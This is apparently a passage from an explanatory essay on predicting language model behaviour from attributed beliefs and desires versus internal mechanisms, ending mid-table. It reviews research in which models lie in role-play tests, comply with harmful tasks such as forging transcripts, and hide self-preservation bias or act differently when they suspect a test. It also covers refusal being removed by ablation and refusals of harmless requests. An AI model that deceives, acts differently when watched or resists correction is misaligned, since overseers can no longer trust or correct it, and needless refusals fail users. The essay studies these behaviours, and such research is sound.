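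Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 outputs for a case. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease, or that the player is a werewolf. For a yes-or-no question $j$, the probability that the model answers yes depends on $z$ as follows:

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

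The logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The numbers $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, which Smolin and Wilder estimated from the training cases, set how high the belief must be before the model tends to say yes, and how sharply its answer changes around that point. Suppose a model is equally likely to say yes or no when its belief is 10%. If $\beta_j$ is 3, it says yes about 92% of the time at a belief of 20% and 10% of the time at a belief of 5%. If $\beta_j$ is 1, these figures are 69% and 32%, so the decision depends much less on the belief.

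Because $\beta_j$ must be positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without some such restriction, the hidden number could not explain anything, because a flexible enough formula can encode any behavior in a single number. Smolin and Wilder also tried two hidden numbers and a more flexible curve, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

They tested the predictions on cases they had not used to fit the formula. They estimated $z$ from a model's three probability judgments and predicted its 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases with different outcomes that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The predictions also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' outputs. Less capable models scored much lower. Their decisions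 tended to follow the inferred belief, but the relationship was weak and noisy.

These predictions concern new cases but familiar types of question, so Smolin and Wilder also tried harder tests. They replaced the separate settings for each question with a shared formula that uses the threshold $\tau_j$ implied by the instructions:

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,\bigl[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau_j)\bigr]$$

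Smolin and Wilder fitted the predictive model to two of the three ways of stating the problem, such as thresholds and costs, and predicted answers to the third. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted answers in the third, and finally changed the wording and the domain together. When they estimated a language model's beliefs from its other decisions, predictions for the best language models ranked cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. The predictions explained less when Werewolf was the new domain and Smolin and Wilder used only the probability judgments. For weaker language models, accuracy fell significantly in all the harder tests.

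The weaker models also treated equivalent problems differently. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same choice in another form. Their decisions still depended on the inferred belief, but changed at the wrong thresholds. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the thresholds it had been given. So the formula fits a weak model badly both because the model's decisions are noisy and because it doesn't apply the stated rule consistently.

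Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which all 16 answers had the required format. This filter removed very few cases for most models, but it left only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If that model was also less coherent on the dropped cases, its Werewolf results may look better than they should.

These results are much stronger than a correct prediction about the lectern, because the attributed belief has to fit many answers at once and predicts answers the forecaster hasn't seen. The forecaster also needs very little evidence. For the best models, the one stated probability gave Smolin and Wilder over 90% of the predictive performance they got from all the other answers together, measured by how far concordance rose above chance.

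However, nobody predicted the same decisions from the models' activations, so the study shows that belief attribution can work well here, but not that it works better than studying the internals. The results also don't separate belief attribution from the design stance, because a simple program that calculated a risk score for each patient and compared it with the stated threshold would pass the tests easily. Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs.

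The study also tests beliefs more than desires. The instructions usually state what counts as a good outcome, so the forecaster doesn't have to work out what the model wants. When a user asks for help with an open-ended project, the forecaster has less information about what the model will try to achieve.

### Moving into a wall

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to infer which desires to attribute to a model. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a small grid of walls and open cells. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it received the whole grid as text, wrote out some reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions.

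Probes trained on the model's activations estimated its beliefs. Before the model began reasoning, the probes were 100% accurate on whether it had the key and whether the door was open, even in situations they hadn't been trained on. They identified the model's exact cell only 34.8% of the time, but their top prediction was at most one step away in 95.5% of cases. After reasoning, accuracy fell to about 89% on the key and the door and to 13.1% on the exact cell.

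Okcu and colleagues inferred the model's desires by looking for values that would make its actual moves sensible. They calculated a value $g(s)$ for each situation $s$ from the model's activations, and adjusted the calculation until moves toward high-value situations matched the moves the model had made. In new situations, these values predicted 29.2% of the model's moves when it had to answer without reasoning, and 45.2% when it reasoned first. Random guessing among four moves would get 25%, and always guessing the most common move could do better.

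This is a poor result for a forecast based on attributed desires, but a simpler attribution would probably have done better. When Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move, it chose one on a shortest route 76.7% of the time. Someone who assumed only that the model could read the map and wanted to reach the goal would have predicted such a move. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the 45.2%, because several moves can be equally good and the model sometimes changed its mind after an interruption. Still, the 45.2% figure shows the limits of one way of estimating values, not of belief-desire attribution in general.

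The activations also encoded the best move more clearly than the move the model would make. In a related experiment on a grid with four rooms, the accuracy of the same kind of value model rose from 45.4% to 96.0% when the researchers trained it to predict the best moves instead of the model's own.

Okcu and colleagues measured how badly each move fitted the estimated beliefs and values. If $q$ is the probe's distribution over possible situations, and $T(s,a)$ is the situation that follows when the model takes action $a$ in situation $s$, the belief-action gap is

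$$R = \max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\bigl[g(T(s,a'))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\bigl[g(T(s,a))\bigr]$$

Suppose the probe gives an 80% chance that the model is in a cell where moving up is worth 5 and a 20% chance that it is in one where moving up is worth 0, and moving left is worth 3 in both. Moving up is worth 4 on average, so a model that moves left has a gap of 1. Across all the decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The model's moves therefore fit its estimated beliefs better after reasoning, even though the probes measured those beliefs less precisely.

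In the three most striking failures, the model tried to move into a wall. When Okcu and colleagues asked it separately about the same grid, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. A forecaster who knew those answers and assumed the model wanted to reach the goal would have confidently predicted a different move.

We can't estimate how often this happens from three decisions picked from a set of failures. The separate questions may also have led the model to check something it hadn't checked when choosing its move. In that case, it didn't know about the wall at the time, and the forecaster was wrong about its beliefs rather than about whether it would act on them. This explanation is plausible, but accepting it makes answers to later questions weaker evidence of what the model believed earlier.

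Changes in the model's answers about the grid also explained few of its changes of plan. Okcu and colleagues recorded 682 occasions on which the model's favored move changed during reasoning. At least one of its answers about the current situation switched between right and wrong on only 14 of those occasions. The answers did help somewhat to predict whether the model was about to abandon a best move. Adding them to a forecast based on its behavior raised the average precision, a score on which 1 is perfect, from 0.273 to 0.334.

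Changing the text of the model's reasoning gave much more control over its moves than changing its activations. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to that choice if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%. Even at 95% or above, it switched 62.5% of the time. Adding a steering direction to the activations produced the intended move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing the activations at the last twelve tokens of reasoning with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. Other interventions on the activations might work better, but in this experiment a forecaster would have done well to assume that the model would act on its written reasoning.

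The two studies are compatible. Smolin and Wilder found that belief-based predictions worked well for capable models making single decisions with stated payoffs, while Okcu and colleagues studied one fairly small model on a task with many steps. Smolin and Wilder say it is still unknown whether such predictions succeed beyond single decisions.

### Beliefs that change with the prompt

People who work with language models often predict their behavior successfully by attributing beliefs to them. Smith and colleagues describe a programmer who sees Gemini suggesting the wrong commands, concludes that Gemini thinks the project uses one software tool when it uses another, and names the right tool in the prompt. The programmer can predict that this will help without knowing anything about Gemini's internals.

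Beliefs attributed to a model in one conversation are harder to carry over to another. If a model says something in one conversation and contradicts it in the next, it may be lying, playing a part, or working from different beliefs. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, Gemini kept identifying itself as Qwen, and they found it very hard to make it stop. Someone who assumed that Gemini always believes it is Gemini would conclude that it was lying.

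Smith and colleagues think the prompt changed what Gemini believed. They also considered the design-stance explanation that developers train Gemini to stick to its system prompt. But the effect didn't appear when the researchers told Gemini to pretend to be Qwen, or gave it a much less plausible identity. A model that merely obeyed its system prompt should have kept up those roles too. In this case, asking what Gemini found believable predicted its behavior better than assuming it would follow instructions.

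Other prompts seem to produce role-play without changing the model's beliefs. One honesty test casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility under the White House and has to tell the US president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the president, but it also described its posture and gaze as a novelist would. When asked what job someone who writes prompts like this probably has, it very often suggested a researcher in AI safety or machine learning. When Smith and colleagues told it that it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini.

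A forecaster can often tell from the prompt what role the model will play. If a user asks the Assistant to write to Inês as a pompous duke, we expect a pompous refusal in Portuguese. It is harder to predict how far the role extends, for instance whether the duke will also give false information about train times. The prompt may not make this clear, and the model's earlier answers outside the role may be a poor guide.

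Smith and colleagues also argue that a language model's behavior is harder to interpret than an animal's. If we know what an animal wants, we can often infer what it believes from what it does, and hunger or fear is usually a reasonable guess. With a language model, we are often unsure about both its beliefs and its desires, so several combinations may explain the same behavior. Smolin and Wilder mostly avoided this problem by stating the payoffs. In a conversation, the model does little except produce words, so the forecaster also has few actions to compare them with.

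Even a model's own reasoning can change its apparent beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a single case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers that followed different reasoning still predicted a model's decisions to some extent, but answers that followed the same reasoning as the decision usually predicted it better. So a forecaster who has read the model's reasoning as well as the prompt knows more about what the model will believe when it answers.

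### How people generalize from a model's answers

So far, these forecasts have mostly come from formulas or from what a sensible person would expect. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) is an early study of what people actually expect. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked again. They call the way people revise their estimates the human generalization function, and they collected 18,972 examples across 79 kinds of task.

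For most random pairs of questions, the first answer didn't change people's expectations about the second. When it did, people seemed to reason much as they would about a person's expertise. For example, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate these changes, and it predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would probably change people's expectations about a question on metabolism. People were also more likely to change their expectations after a wrong answer than after a correct one.

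Such reasoning can fail badly when a model lacks an ability that a person with its other abilities would have. Llama 2 70B correctly tracked one soccer player through a series of position changes but got a nearly identical question about a teammate wrong. People who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right. Shanahan's warning applies to mistakes of this kind.

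Vafa and colleagues also used the small model to estimate what people would expect of eight larger models, then compared these estimates with the larger models' answers. For users who rely on a model when they are more than 50% confident in it, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For cautious users who need 99% confidence, wrong answers count far more heavily, and GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, below the much weaker Alpaca 7B at 0.392. The difference is small, but it suggests that GPT-4's good answers led people to trust it on questions it couldn't answer.

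These models are now old, and people have had time to learn what chatbots are like, so the figures may no longer hold. The survey also covered only predictions of whether an answer would be right. Someone could do badly at those and still predict the message to Inês well, because following a clear request and answering a hard question require different abilities from the model.

Researchers have more recently asked whether a model's explanations of its own behavior help others predict that behavior. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people and language models predict a model's answers to altered questions, with and without seeing its explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examines unusual behavior and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and reports results from language models as forecasters. Each forecaster reads a transcript and predicts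 what the model being studied will do if the prompt changes.

Five forecasting models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, did no better when they also had an explanation from the model whose behavior they were predicting. This was true whether that model was Qwen3 8B or the much larger Qwen3.5 397B. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weaker forecasters but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the Qwen models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behavior, and these claims were often wrong.

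This can be consistent with Smolin and Wilder's finding that a capable model's stated probability predicts its decisions well, because the two tasks differ. When a model estimates a patient's risk, it makes much the same judgment it will need to decide whether to recommend a test. To explain what would have changed its answer, a model has to predict its own behavior on prompts it hasn't seen, and it can get that prediction wrong for the same reasons anyone else could.

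## Refusal and predictions about an altered model

If someone asks a chatbot for help with a crime, belief-desire attribution and the design stance both predict that it will refuse, and they are usually right. Examining the model's internals adds little to this prediction unless someone has altered the model. Researchers found in 2024 that refusal in the chat models they studied depended heavily on a single direction in the models' activations, and that suppressing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing.

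The user's prompt doesn't reveal such a change, so someone who reasoned from the Assistant's usual beliefs and desires would wrongly predict a refusal. How much this counts against the method depends on what the alteration changed and on whether we can reasonably expect anyone to predict the behavior of a model that someone has tampered with.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides danger. A user may ask for something the model can't do, leave out necessary information, or talk to the model as though it had a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, sorted prompts from four datasets into eleven such categories and looked for a direction for each category in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

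The directions were related but distinct. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, though several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for dangerous or inappropriate requests resembled one another more than they resembled those for missing abilities or missing information.

Joad and colleagues then strengthened each direction in turn and gave the models 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each. Strengthening almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly all the prompts, harmful and harmless. Refusal rates this high hide any differences between the directions, but refusals of harmful and harmless prompts also rose together at weaker settings.

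The choice of direction mainly affected the wording. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, the model stressed that it wasn't human. The direction for incomplete requests produced terse expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions produced remarks about illegality or harm. So if we described a model as "confused by the request", we would predict its wording fairly well, but we wouldn't expect it to decline clear requests too.

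Sparse autoencoders suggested an explanation. Many kinds of refusal share a small set of features, and a larger number of specialized features match particular styles or subjects. The eleven directions seem to be different mixtures of these features, so strengthening any one direction also strengthens the shared features.

Suppressing the direction for dangerous requests had a narrower effect. The models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories for missing abilities, missing information and treating the model as a person. Someone who took the 2024 finding to cover every refusal would have expected these refusals to disappear too. Joad and colleagues don't claim that the pattern holds in much larger models.

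### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. Removing refusal from one of these models might therefore leave its judgment that a request is harmful intact, even if that judgment was why it refused.

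They compared the hidden states at the end of the user's request with those just before the reply. When a model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, harmfulness can't be told apart from refusal, so the model's mistakes are more informative. At the end of the request, harmless requests that the model later refused resembled other harmless requests, and harmful ones that it later accepted mostly resembled other harmful ones. Just before the reply, the hidden states instead grouped by whether the model would refuse.

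Zhao and colleagues then asked the models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction made Qwen2 answer "Certainly" instead, while strengthening the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". If the two directions represented the same judgment, strengthening either one should have changed the answer in the same way.

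This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not affect the model's judgment. Refusals often begin with "No", so strengthening the refusal direction may have made that answer more likely regardless of the model's judgment. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would avoid this problem.

Zhao and colleagues also examined models further trained to accept harmful requests. The models' harmfulness scores, which measure how closely their hidden states resemble those for harmful requests, hardly changed. The researchers report a similar result for the representation of refusal. So someone who read either score and assumed it still controlled the reply would have wrongly predicted a refusal.

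Models also don't judge every harmful request they accept to be harmful. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness score to classify harmful requests that the models had accepted without any alteration. It labeled 93.9% of them harmful in Llama 2, 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. For most of the Llama 2 requests, the explanation would be that the model recognized the harm and complied anyway. In Qwen2, the score did not label almost half of the requests harmful, so failure to recognize the harm is an equally good explanation for many of them.

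Suppose the altered model still judges a request to be harmful but no longer refuses it. Belief-desire attribution can describe this easily, since people sometimes know that an act is harmful and don't care. We would attribute the same belief but a different desire, and predict that the model will help with the request but still call it harmful if we ask. We could also say that the model still cares but has lost the ability to refuse.

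These descriptions imply different responses to a request to describe a photo that the model can't see. An agent that had only stopped caring about harm would still decline, whereas one that couldn't say no would try to answer. Joad and colleagues found that many refusals of this general kind disappeared and many remained, so neither description fits well on its own. Nobody would choose between them without first learning that the model had been altered.

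Refusals of harmless requests pose a different problem because they occur in unaltered models. A model may refuse a question that merely sounds dangerous, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room. In Llama 2, the harmfulness score correctly labeled as harmless all the refused harmless requests that Zhao and colleagues tested. If we attribute to the Assistant the belief that such a request is harmless and the desire to help, we should predict that it will answer. We could also attribute a desire to avoid anything that looks bad, but to predict which requests the Assistant would then refuse, we would need to know which words or phrasings tend to trigger refusals.

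### The comparison with brain stimulation

A defender of belief-desire attribution can object that altering a model makes the test unfair. Anyone who takes the intentional stance toward a system assumes that it works as designed. If somebody secretly rewired a chess computer during a game, its opponent would wrongly expect it to play the best move, but we wouldn't conclude that looking for the best move is a poor way to predict chess computers.

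People are no easier to predict under such conditions. In the ultimatum game, one player offers to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (Darby and Pascual-Leone, 2017) describes an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area toward the front of the brain, raised people's acceptance rate for unfair offers by 35.4 percentage points, though they still judged the offers to be just as unfair. In another experiment, stimulating this area made people punish wrongdoers less severely without changing how much they blamed them.

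These cases closely resemble that of a model that still represents a request as harmful but no longer refuses it. A friend who knew how much a player resented unfairness would have confidently but wrongly predicted that the player would reject the offer. We don't take such failures as a reason to stop explaining people in terms of beliefs and desires.

The comparison also shows that knowing which part somebody has altered can be of little help in predicting the effect. Someone who knew only that an experimenter had stimulated the right prefrontal cortex could easily have predicted the wrong change. Darby and Pascual-Leone warn that the physiological effects of particular kinds of stimulation remain unknown, and that journals tend to publish positive results. *Empathy Moderates the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports that people punished unfair offers slightly more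 after stimulation of the same area, spending an average of 1.30 units of money instead of 1.14, though the effect became clear only after the analysis accounted for their empathy scores. In another experiment that Darby and Pascual-Leone describe, one type of stimulation made people offer more when the other player could punish them and less when that player couldn't.

Researchers who alter a language model can record every activation, apply exactly the same change across thousands of prompts, and compare the results with an untouched copy. Even if this is an unfair advantage over the mental description, it gives them knowledge that the description lacks. "It doesn't want to cause harm" gives no reason to expect that a shared core of features will affect refusals of both dangerous and incomplete requests, or that a model can keep its representation of harm and still comply.

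Another, more practical reply to the objection is that people do have to predict how altered models will behave. Developers retrain models, companies adapt open models for their products, and researchers steer models during safety tests. Anyone deciding whether to use one of these models needs to know how it will behave after the change.

It isn't always clear which models count as intact. The Assistant itself comes from altering a network that could only continue text. If a company retrains a model to accept every request, the new model works as designed. Anyone who knew about the retraining could predict compliance from the design stance, or by attributing different desires to the model, without looking at its activations. Someone who predicts refusal is wrong mainly because they don't know about the change.

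The same point limits how much credit the mechanistic forecaster deserves. Joad and colleagues chose their steering strengths by trying several and looking for one at which a model refused at least 90% of harmful prompts, so the high refusal rate was not a forecast. The parallel rise in refusals of harmless prompts and the differences in wording are more informative.

### Steering whether a model represents itself as being tested

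Some alterations are easy to describe in mental terms. A forecaster told that Haiku now intends to end its line on "green", or that GPT-4o has taken on a toxic persona, could predict the gist of what each model wrote. So mental descriptions can be useful for altered models, at least when they are accurate and have clear implications for behavior.

Test awareness is a harder case because the effect of believing it is being tested depends on what the model wants. An agent that thinks examiners are watching might refuse a harmful task to make a good impression, or it might comply because it thinks the task is only an exercise and nobody will be hurt.

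Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, studied three open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained probes to distinguish reasoning that mentioned being tested from reasoning that dealt only with the task, and then edited the weights to make the models more or less aware of tests. QwQ's reasoning showed this awareness on 17.7% of prompts before the edits, 0.8% after the edit to decrease it, and 57.9% after the edit to increase it.

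They then gave the models 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript. One task in each pair used a real name, such as Stanford University, and the other used an obviously made-up one, such as Test University. The table shows how often the models carried out the tasks.

| Model | Name in the task | Unaltered | Less test-aware | More test-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
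| QwQ 32B | Made-up | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | Made-up | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen 32B | Real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen 32B | Made-up | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

The first column of percentages comes from the unaltered models. All three complied more often when the name was made up, which fits the idea that they object less when nobody seems likely to be hurt. A forecaster who had seen only these figures could reasonably predict that the models would comply more if their test awareness were raised and less if it were lowered. This happened in QwQ and Distill-Qwen.

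In Qwen3, however, reducing test awareness roughly doubled compliance with the real names. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that reasoning about tests had made the unaltered model less likely to comply. If so, increasing awareness should have lowered compliance, but compliance rose slightly. The edit may have changed something besides the belief. Abdelnabi and Salem allowed edits up to five times as strong for reducing awareness as for increasing it. Comparing the awareness-reducing edit with an equally strong edit in a random direction would help show whether the difference in strength mattered.

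The probes couldn't have predicted the reversal either. They distinguished the two kinds of passage with 93% to 95% accuracy, and the edits raised or lowered how often each model mentioned tests, as expected. But neither result shows whether a model that thinks about tests will be more or less willing to forge a transcript.

Results from other models vary too. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing test awareness in Nemotron 49B hardly changed a measure of self-preservation bias, while inducing test awareness lowered the measure from 56.7% to 39.9%. These results fit an agent that hides its bias when it suspects a test but rarely suspected one before it was altered. Only 0.8% of the unaltered model's responses contained words associated with test awareness, so there may have been little test awareness to suppress.

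Suppressing Claude models' representations of test awareness seems to increase misaligned behavior slightly. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting these representations modestly increased some misaligned behavior. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a secondhand account, says that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misalignment rose from 0% to 8% in a similar experiment. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

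A forecast based on attributed mental states can get the direction of an effect wrong, even when the forecast seems obvious. In the blog post *Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning*, akulakov reports that Anthropic found that steering a model toward peaceful and relaxed emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering it toward frustration and paranoia made them less common. Most people would probably have guessed the opposite. The reported explanation is that the calmer model deliberated less, which makes sense in human terms once we know the result. Because this report is secondhand, it is more useful as an example of how such a forecast could fail than as firm evidence that one did.

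Being able to change a model also doesn't guarantee being able to predict an unaltered one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) derived a direction for test awareness in each of six open models. At the best layer, it correctly ranked more than 70% of pairs of a test prompt and an ordinary prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. They then had another model judge whether the replies to 1,000 test prompts showed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's replies showed none.

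The internal score barely predicted which prompts would produce the exceptions. Its correlation with the judge's score never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in most of the models a random direction predicted about as well. Yet steering along the same direction raised the average judge's score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Artificially strengthening a direction can therefore change what a model says even though the direction's ordinary variation predicts very little.

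### Conditions for a fair test

The objection about tampering is much weaker if both forecasters know about it. Someone who learns that a friend has taken a strong sedative will expect drowsiness and slow answers, but can still reason about what the friend believes and wants. For a language model, both forecasters should learn how researchers found the direction, what sort of text activates it, and whether they have strengthened or weakened it. Neither should see any of the altered model's replies.

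The description of the alteration needs some care because "the model now thinks it is being tested" is already an interpretation, and it may be wrong, as it perhaps was for Qwen3. If only the belief-desire forecaster has to rely on it, a bad label could make the method look worse than it is. A label based on watching the altered model behave could also reveal the behavior the forecasters are meant to predict.

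The organizers should also define the outcome before anyone runs the altered model, by choosing the prompts, the strength of the alteration and the number of replies, and deciding what counts as a refusal. They also need a rule for scoring broken output. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3 32B returned empty replies under some combinations of layer and strength, and left these out of their averages. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a forecaster who predicted a breakdown should get credit. Testing an equally large change in a random direction would show how much of the effect comes from general damage.

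Where possible, the test should include an unaltered model that acquires the same belief from its prompt. The made-up names in Abdelnabi and Salem's tasks come close to this. If steering changes only the belief that a task is a test, its effects should resemble those of a prompt that makes the task look like a test. A large difference would suggest that the steering did something else and that the mental description is incomplete.

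Joad and colleagues' direction for incomplete requests shows how such a test could work. A forecaster who assumed that strengthening it would make a model think information was missing might predict that the model would ask questions about vague requests and answer clear ones normally. A forecaster who knew about the shared core would predict that the model would refuse most requests of any kind. In Gemma, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 50% to 94%, as the second forecaster would expect. They rose to 70% in Llama but were 47% in Qwen, so the second forecaster would have been wrong about Qwen. To score the first forecaster properly, someone would have to classify the prompts as vague or clear before running the model.

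Several of the earlier cases don't need these precautions. Glitch tokens, ordinary copying and the failure to repeat a word all occur in unaltered models, with the whole request visible. Even if a defender calls an untrained embedding a design flaw, the developer released the model with it. The objection applies to the experiments that removed induction heads or switched off sink neurons, since someone who didn't know about those changes couldn't fairly be expected to predict their effects.

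## Forecasts made in advance and explanations found afterwards

Rumbelow and Watkins saw ChatGPT fail to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp" and then explained why. Land and Bartolo later used much the same explanation to predict which other tokens models would fail to repeat, and then tested those tokens. Most people would count the successful predictions as stronger evidence for the explanation than the failure that prompted it. Philosophers of science disagree about whether the order of events justifies this.

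*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) defines a hypothesis as accommodating an observation if someone designed it to fit that observation, and as predicting the observation if it fits without such design. By this definition, a hypothesis can predict something people already knew. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein developed general relativity, but many philosophers say the theory predicted the oddity because Einstein apparently didn't use it to construct the theory.

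The philosopher Peter Lipton, in an essay for the Cambridge HPS Department, illustrates the appeal of prediction with two archers. One hits a bullseye on a barn, while the other shoots at a bare barn and then paints a bullseye around his arrow. Lipton thinks this comparison helps us assess the archers, but we want to assess the theory. A theory makes the same claims whether someone proposes it before or after seeing the data, and different data would have refuted it in either case. The economist John Maynard Keynes likewise called the special value of prediction imaginary.

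Lipton still defends prediction, for a different reason. A scientist who already has the data may complicate a theory to make it fit, perhaps without noticing, but one who doesn't know the result can't know which complication to add. Similarly, a doctor in a drug trial judges patients more reliably when they don't know which patients took the drug.

On this view, timing matters only as a sign of whether someone has adjusted the theory to fit the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls such views weak predictivism and illustrates them with coin tosses. If someone correctly predicts 99 apparently random tosses, we would trust their forecast of the hundredth, but not the forecast of someone who had watched the 99 tosses and then guessed. But if the tosses alternated between heads and tails, we would trust both people about equally, because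 we could see the pattern for ourselves.

### A curve that fits any five points

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, base their account on overfitting, which means fitting the random errors in the data as well as the real pattern. Suppose a researcher steers a model at strengths 1 to 5 and measures harm scores of 1.1, 1.9, 3.2, 3.9 and 5.1, with a typical random error of 0.15. A straight line, which has two adjustable numbers, misses each score slightly and predicts about 6.0 at strength 6. A curve with five adjustable numbers fits all five scores exactly and predicts 10.1. This exact fit is no evidence for the curve, because a curve with five adjustable numbers can be made to fit any five scores.

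The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to weigh fit against simplicity. A type of curve $M$ scores

$$\log \Pr(\text{data} \mid L(M)) - k$$

where $L(M)$ is the best-fitting curve of that type and $k$ is the number of adjustable numbers. In the example, the line loses 1.6 points for its poorer fit, while the curve loses 3 points for its three extra adjustable numbers. The line therefore wins by 1.4 points, and we can calculate this without knowing when anyone proposed either of them.

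The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hitchcock and Sober's example of two imaginary scientists. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, but that evidence matters only if we can't score both theories.

People who explain a language model's behavior usually can't tell how many adjustable numbers their explanation contains. Nobody knows how many there are in "it wants approval but fears looking dishonest", or in a circuit that someone found after trying hundreds of components. Whether the explanation came before or after the data is therefore more informative here than it is in curve fitting. Testing an explanation on data that wasn't used to build it gives similar protection to forecasting in advance, even if the data already existed. Smolin and Wilder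 did this when they fitted their formula to some cases and tested it on others.

### What an advance forecast should include

A proper advance forecast is recorded, preferably in public, before the observation. It specifies the inputs and the outcome clearly enough for a stranger to score it, and it excludes outcomes that someone might reasonably have expected. The forecaster also records the misses so that others can calculate a hit rate. "The model will behave oddly with rare tokens" excludes almost nothing. "The model will fail to repeat at least 100 of these 1,000 tokens, and at most one in 1,000 of the others" would qualify if the forecaster published it with the list before running the test.

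Few of the forecasts in the earlier cases have a public date, so readers usually have to trust that the forecast came before the result. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, cite the view that lying about this order would be dishonesty similar to fabricating results. But Dellsén points out that someone who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to manipulate the data, whereas nobody could have faked existing data to support a hypothesis that didn't exist yet. This risk matters less for open models, because anyone can download the weights and repeat the test.

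An explanation can also be well supported even if it was designed to fit. The philosopher Deborah Mayo asks whether a hypothesis has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of calculating a class's average test score from the students' scores. The calculated average must fit the scores, but a wrong average would not have fitted them. In contrast, an explanation found by searching through many candidates can fit by chance. A researcher who compares 1,000 features with some behavior, and accepts any match that chance would produce 5% of the time, should expect about 50 matches even if none of the features is related to the behavior.

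### The cases in order of knowledge

In the table, "reconstructed" means that someone worked out the forecast after seeing the outcome. "Reported with the result" means that outsiders can't check whether the forecast came before the outcome. "Altered" means that researchers had retrained, steered or otherwise changed the model.

| Case | Belief-desire forecast | Mechanistic forecast | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
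| Glitch tokens | Reconstructed | Rumbelow and Watkins explained the first failures afterwards; Land and Bartolo ranked other tokens before testing them | Intact |
| Same text, different tokens | Reconstructed | Tang and colleagues chose repairs by observing the model | Intact |
| Copying a repeated sequence | Reconstructed | Elhage and colleagues described the rule before later researchers tested it | Intact |
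| Smeared keys | None | Olsson and colleagues, reported with the result | Altered |
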